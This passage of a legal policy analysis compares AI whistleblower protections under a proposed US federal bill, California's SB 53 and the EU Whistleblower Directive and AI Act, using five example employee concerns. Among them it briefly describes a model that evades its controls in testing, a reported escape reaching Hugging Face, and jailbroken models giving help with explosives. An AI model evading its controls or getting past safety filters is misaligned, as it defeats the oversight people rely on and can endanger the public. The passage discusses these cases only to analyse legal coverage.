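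They somewhat overstate the burden. The bill protects a report of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is a violation, so the tester doesn't have to prove that the filter was inadequate. She needs good grounds for thinking so, such as a few reworded prompts that still work. But the wording creates another problem at the start of a case. If an employee discovers a danger on Monday, tells her manager on Tuesday, and the manager fires her on Wednesday, the company can argue that it had not yet had time to respond, so there was no failure for her to report. She could reply that firing her was the failure, but it would be odd for her protection to depend on that.

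Removing the phrase looks like the better choice, though there is a case for keeping it. Every advanced model poses some danger, and a company that has dealt with a risk sensibly might reasonably object to an employee reporting it as misconduct. But the requirement that a danger be substantial and specific already excludes many of those reports, and protecting the rest does the company little harm if the official who receives them can see that it acted well.

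Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover breaches of state law on AI. States impose most of the specific duties on AI developers, so a researcher who reports that a company is ignoring its safety framework under SB 53 would have no claim under the federal bill unless the facts also fitted another clause. California's own statute would protect many such researchers, but the federal bill offers double back pay, and employees in other states may not be able to rely on Californian law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers violations of "any law", state or federal. The proposed amendment is narrower because it would cover state laws only where they relate to AI. It would also add state regulators and attorneys general as recipients of reports. Gitau and colleagues concede that a federal remedy for reporting breaches of state law brings legal complications.

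### The five example concerns

| Concern | Most promising clause | Likely result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evading controls | Danger to public safety | Covered if the model is capable of serious damage | Whether harm is likely and near |
| Explosives | Danger to public safety | Covered | Whether a partial fix is an appropriate response |
| Poorly secured weights | AI security vulnerability | Covered | Whether the model is still state of the art |
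| Manipulative chatbot | Danger to public health | Uncertain | Whether the harm is serious enough |
| Inequality | None | Not covered | Whether the effect extends to health |

The case of the model that evades its controls is the hardest to predict. The company would say that nothing happened outside a test and that any harm is speculative. The employee would do best to describe what the model could do next, for example by showing that it can find and exploit flaws in other companies' systems. After an escape like the one that reached Hugging Face, the employee could argue the case much more easily by pointing to actual harm, as Chambers did with the accidents. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened to an employee who had warned the government before that incident. Under the bill, that employee would have a good case if the warning was specific.

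Compared with SB 53, the federal bill helps the tester in the explosives case most, because it has no list of weapons and no minimum number of deaths. The company's false statements may also protect the tester under a second clause, which covers breaches of federal law.

An employee concerned about the weights needs to show only a lapse that could let someone steal them. Sharing a memo with the board, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did at OpenAI, might not qualify. The bill covers internal disclosures to supervisors and other individuals "working for the employer", and it isn't obvious that an outside director fits either description.

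For the chatbot, reports of psychotic episodes or self-harm among users would be evidence of past harm to health. Evidence that users feel attached to the product and spend too long with it would probably not meet the test, although the case is stronger if the users are children. The bill's definition of an artificial system could also be an obstacle, because it excludes any "common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", such as word processors and map navigation. A company that had put the chatbot inside a popular messaging app could argue that the exclusion applies.

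The inequality study falls outside the bill because unequal incomes are not in themselves a danger to safety, health or national security. The bill might cover the study if the product decided, for example, which patients receive treatment.

### Trade secrets and dangerous information

The most serious objection to a wide definition is that reports can disclose sensitive information. An employee who reports a security flaw may have to explain how to exploit it, and one who reports a dangerous capability may have to reveal the prompts that produce it. Joshua Achiam had this worry about the 2024 letter, and protecting reports on more subjects creates more occasions for such disclosures.

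LawAI responds that legislators can protect reports on a wide range of subjects while limiting who may receive them to a narrow set of secure recipients. An employee could then report almost any serious danger, but only to people able to keep the details confidential. The employee can often leave out the most dangerous details too. For example, they can tell an official that a model gives effective help with explosives without sharing the prompts.

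The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already gives people immunity under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in court papers filed under seal. If an employer leaves notice of this immunity out of its confidentiality agreements, it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee under the act.

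But the immunity covers suspected violations of law, so it has the same gap as California's section 1102.5, and the federal bill may not close it. The bill calls a failure to respond to a danger an "AI violation" but doesn't forbid it, so a court might not treat the failure as a violation of law. The bill also protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure. A company could therefore argue that neither statute protects an employee who reveals a trade secret about a danger that breaks no law. The ban on waivers stops the company from relying on a contract, but trade secret law applies without one. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that extends the immunity to every concern the bill protects.

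The bill's recipients include any member of Congress. There are 535 voting members, and many have no secure way to receive the details of a jailbreak. The bill also doesn't require any recipient to keep a report confidential. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend that agencies have systems to protect both the information and the whistleblower's identity, and enough technical expertise to evaluate what they receive.

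Ganz and Koch advise against protecting disclosure to the public in the United States, arguing that it would be unprecedented. Yet the Gitau paper, which they co-wrote with two others and published the same month, recommends such protection under any of three conditions: other channels have failed to act within a reasonable time; the employee reasonably believes those channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence; or the employee reasonably believes there is an imminent and serious danger. Classified information would stay excluded. These conditions are more precise than the fourth principle of the 2024 letter, but the second would let an employee skip every official recipient based on a prediction of how they would behave.

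"Unprecedented" is too strong in any case. Chambers spoke to a newspaper, and the court protected what she said about the parkway. Federal employees have this protection when they speak to the press, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release. But releasing a park police chief's staffing numbers is much less dangerous than releasing a model's weights, so her case only weakly supports giving AI employees the same freedom.

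### Would a wide law bring a flood of weak reports?

There is little direct evidence either way. Most reports go to managers, and nobody outside the company counts them. New York and Illinois recently widened their laws, so a researcher could compare claims before and after, but a rise in claims would not show that the additional reports were weak.

The number of dismissed cases is a poor measure of how many whistleblower claims are unfounded. Gitau and colleagues recount that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud. Many failed because the employee worked for a subsidiary of a listed company rather than for the company itself, which has no bearing on whether the reported fraud was real.

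The federal experience since 1978 is mildly reassuring. Courts have readily rejected vague warnings and general criticism, and Congress has kept the test. But a judge applies it only after an employee has reported something and suffered retaliation, so officials still have to read poor reports. The test can deter vague reports only from people who know that such reports are unprotected. The bill also offers no reward for reporting, which removes one motive for speculative claims.

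### Where the proposals stand

S. 1792 has not moved since it was introduced and referred to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried a second route on 24 June 2026 by submitting Senate amendment 6115 to the annual defence bill. According to the Congressional Record (2026), the amendment was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning senators could call it up later but had not adopted it. Sayidali and colleagues say its protections are nearly identical to those of S. 1792. They also say it adds contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them.

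The defence bill then stalled in the Senate, where a vote to take it up failed 50 to 46, according to the watchdog group POGO (2026). The House had passed its own version in July, 216 to 212. By 18 September, negotiators from the two chambers were preparing to merge the texts, possibly using the Senate committee's version without floor amendments. In that case, amendment 6115 would be in the final law only if the negotiators added it.

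In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of a broader proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which was still a draft in August. Section 113 would ban retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues count the draft as a step forward only "to an extent" and consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal.

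The draft defines catastrophic risk almost as California does, with the same thresholds, but it doesn't require all the harm to come from a single incident. Its definition of a critical safety incident is much wider and includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, a failure of its safeguards and a loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. Tying protection to catastrophic risk would bring California's threshold into federal law. If protection were tied to critical safety incidents instead, it could cover three of the five example concerns: a model that evades its controls, a jailbroken model that helps with explosives, and weights that someone has actually stolen.

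The choice matters more because the draft would also suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) lists the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those affected, but notes that laws of general application would survive. New York's and Illinois's general whistleblower statutes would therefore probably remain in force. Californians would keep section 1102.5, but could lose the SB 53 duties whose violation they can currently report under it.

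## The European Union: breaches of listed laws

Workers in the European Union have to point to a breach of law, as workers in California do under section 1102.5. But the EU has a detailed statute on AI, so its workers can point to many more possible breaches.

The protection comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. It covers ten areas of EU law, including product safety, public health, consumer protection, and privacy and network security, and an annex lists the laws in each. It also covers fraud against the EU budget and breaches of competition and other internal-market rules. A directive binds governments, not companies, so each member state had to write this one into national law by December 2021.

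A "breach" includes conduct that complies with the wording of a listed law but defeats its purpose. A worker may also report a breach that has not yet happened but is very likely to, or an attempt to conceal one.

To qualify, a worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it and that it fell within the Directive's scope. An engineer may find it harder to judge whether the information is in scope than whether it is true. Contractors, job applicants, shareholders, board members and former staff can all qualify, a much wider group than SB 53's covered employees. If a worker shows that they suffered harm at work after making a report, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had other grounds.

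### Going public

A worker may report inside the company or go straight to a national authority. The Directive protects disclosure to the public in any of three situations:

- The worker has already reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action within three months (six in some cases).
- The worker has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
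- The worker has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

The deadline is more precise than the 2024 letter's condition that other processes had "failed". Gitau and colleagues proposed that the American bill include conditions similar to the Directive's.

A worker who meets the conditions is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. But the Directive, like OpenAI's policy, gives workers no way to speak confidentially with an outside evaluator such as METR, unless the company has appointed that evaluator to run its reporting channel.

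### How the AI Act joined the list

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for companies that sell or use AI in the EU, wherever they are based. The Directive's annex, at least as it stood at the end of 2024, doesn't name the act, but the act itself provides that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" (quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*).

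Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. Until then, the European Commission's position was that protection would not automatically extend to reports about the AI Act, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) disagreed, arguing that the act is a product safety law and that the Directive already covered product safety. A court might not have accepted this argument, since the annex specifies which product safety laws count, but the dispute now matters only for older reports. Also on 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the largest models, gained the power to enforce their developers' duties.

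### What the AI Act makes reportable

Under this approach the protection is as wide as the law behind it, and it also depends on when each rule starts to apply.

| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, including harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Whistleblower protection under Article 87 | 2 August 2026 |
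| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk systems in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The last three dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which added the new bans and postponed the high-risk duties. The stand-alone duties had been due to start on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 87.

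*Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says the ban on harmful manipulation applies only if an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate.

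The act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test their models, including by attacking them, and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. These duties normally apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the definition of systemic risk, which covers foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The definition sets no minimum number of victims, but the risk must be specific to the most capable models and able to spread at scale.

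The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, is more concrete. METR lists the Code's four systemic risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. SB 53 has no equivalent to harmful manipulation. As METR summarises it, the Code's cyber category also lacks SB 53's condition that the model act without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal gang's AI-assisted attack on a power grid would probably count under the Code.

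OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta has not signed it and must show compliance with the act in another way. The Omnibus regulation describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", so an employee who sees a signatory break the Code would do better to report a suspected breach of the act and cite the Code as evidence.

### The five example concerns

An employee who reports the manipulative chatbot has a much stronger claim to protection here than under SB 53, because the listed laws cover manipulation and the AI Act's ban can apply to significant harm to a single person. A related ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age helps if the users are children. The employee still needs grounds to believe that the chatbot distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm, and heavy use alone would not show that. If this argument fails, the employee may be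 able to point to a breach of EU laws on unfair commercial practices or personal data, which are also in the Directive's annex.

Disclosing the inequality study probably remains unprotected. The AI Act doesn't forbid a product from widening the gap between rich and poor, and the company has no general duty to publish such a study. The employee could argue that harm to "society as a whole" is a systemic risk, but inequality is not among the four systemic risks specified in the Code.

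The case would be stronger if the product discriminated unlawfully, for example by sex or ethnic origin. But the annex does not list the EU's equality directives, so the employee would still have to report a breach of another listed law or rely on a wider national statute. The obvious candidate is the AI Act's duty to check the data behind high-risk systems for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but that duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest. For other systems, the amended act allows companies to process sensitive data to look for bias but does not require them to look for it.

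Poorly secured weights are the easiest case. Koivula and Koch, in an overview of the Directive for people who work in AI, give almost the same example of an employee who could safely report inadequate cybersecurity for a model with systemic risk because it violates Article 55. The employee doesn't have to predict what thieves would do with the model. But the Code's minimum security goal covers only insiders and non-state outside attackers, so an employee worried about foreign spies, as Leopold Aschenbrenner was, might have to argue that the act requires more than the Code's minimum.

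If the model that evades its controls is already on the EU market, the company could breach its duty to assess and mitigate the risk of losing control by ignoring the episode, even though nobody has been hurt. But the episode happened in internal testing, and the act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The employee's best argument would be that a breach is very likely because the company is about to release the model in Europe without dealing with the problem.

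Neither the Code's list nor California's includes conventional explosives. The tester could rely on the act's wider definition, which mentions public safety and security, but the company would reply that weaker models give similar help, so the risk is not specific to the most capable ones. The Directive's annex includes a regulation on explosives precursors, but that regulation governs the sale and use of chemicals. The false public statements may be more useful to the tester, because misleading consumers can breach the law on unfair commercial practices.

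### Where the list falls short

A hazard that no listed law covers is outside the Directive, however serious it is. Models that a company uses only in-house may be the most important example. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether risks from internal deployment alone would qualify. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company can avoid the Act's duties for a model it has built into its own system for purely internal purposes, but not if the model poses systemic risk. This suggests in-house use of the largest models is covered. However, the AI Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to a company's "own use in the Union", so a model that runs only in a Californian office might still not be covered. SB 53 is clearer because its definition expressly includes a company's own use of a model.

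When a legal duty is postponed, employees who report failures to meet it can lose protection. For example, an employee of a recruitment software company might discover in December 2026 that nobody checked the training data for bias. Under the original timetable, the company would have been in breach since August. Under the new one, the duty is still a year away, so it would be difficult to argue that a breach is already "very likely to occur". The duty may never arise, because the act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. A company could avoid the duty by selling its product before that date and leaving the design alone, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. The employee would then have to look for a breach of another law, such as the data protection rules.

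National versions of the Directive differ too. All member states had adopted one by July 2025, but Koivula and Koch report that in 2024 the Commission had criticised several over their material scope and their protection against retaliation. Countries have different rules on public disclosure and on whether authorities must accept anonymous reports. They can also protect reports on more subjects than the Directive requires, so a report about a lawful danger could be protected in one country but not in another. Article 87 depends on these national laws, and a worker whose national statute doesn't yet mention the AI Act may have to argue that the statute applies.

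### The case for a list

The main argument for listing laws is that both the worker and the regulator know what to look for. The regulator can also act on the report. The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines for the AI systems it supervises, which include most chatbots built by the developer of the underlying model. If a company resists an investigation, the Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. If a reported danger breaks no law, an official may be able to do little more than warn people.

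This is a good reply for hazards that legislators have already foreseen. It is weaker for new hazards, because officials need to hear about them to know that the law should change, and a list doesn't protect the people who could tell them. The AI Act reduces this problem with its open-ended duty to mitigate systemic risks, but an employee can't easily tell whether a company has broken such a broad duty, so the list loses some of the certainty that justifies it.

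The Directive sensibly addresses the worry that authorities will be flooded with weak reports. Member states may let authorities close clearly minor cases and deal with serious ones first, and the worker stays protected either way. Authorities can therefore manage their workload without narrowing the range of subjects that workers may report.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems the Office supervises, can send a report and documents in any EU language. They can stay anonymous and answer questions through a secure inbox. The Directive gives people who report breaches to EU bodies the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

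The tool accepts reports on more subjects than the Directive protects. AIWI quotes the Office as welcoming information about suspected breaches of the act and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". That is nearly as broad as the 2024 letter. A worker could report a danger that breaks no law and have no claim under the Directive if the employer found out and retaliated. Such a worker would depend on the Office to keep their identity secret. The Office has promised that only three staff members will receive reports and that they will ask for consent before sharing identifying details. It also promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

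People outside the EU may also use the tool, but AIWI notes that the Directive protects people from retaliation only if EU law governs their contracts. SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the recipients of protected reports, so a safety researcher in San Francisco who reports a catastrophic risk to an EU regulator may have no protection under either law.

The Commission's page on the tool does not give the number of reports received. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly figures on reports to their national authorities, where these are available centrally, but it sets no such requirement for the AI Office.
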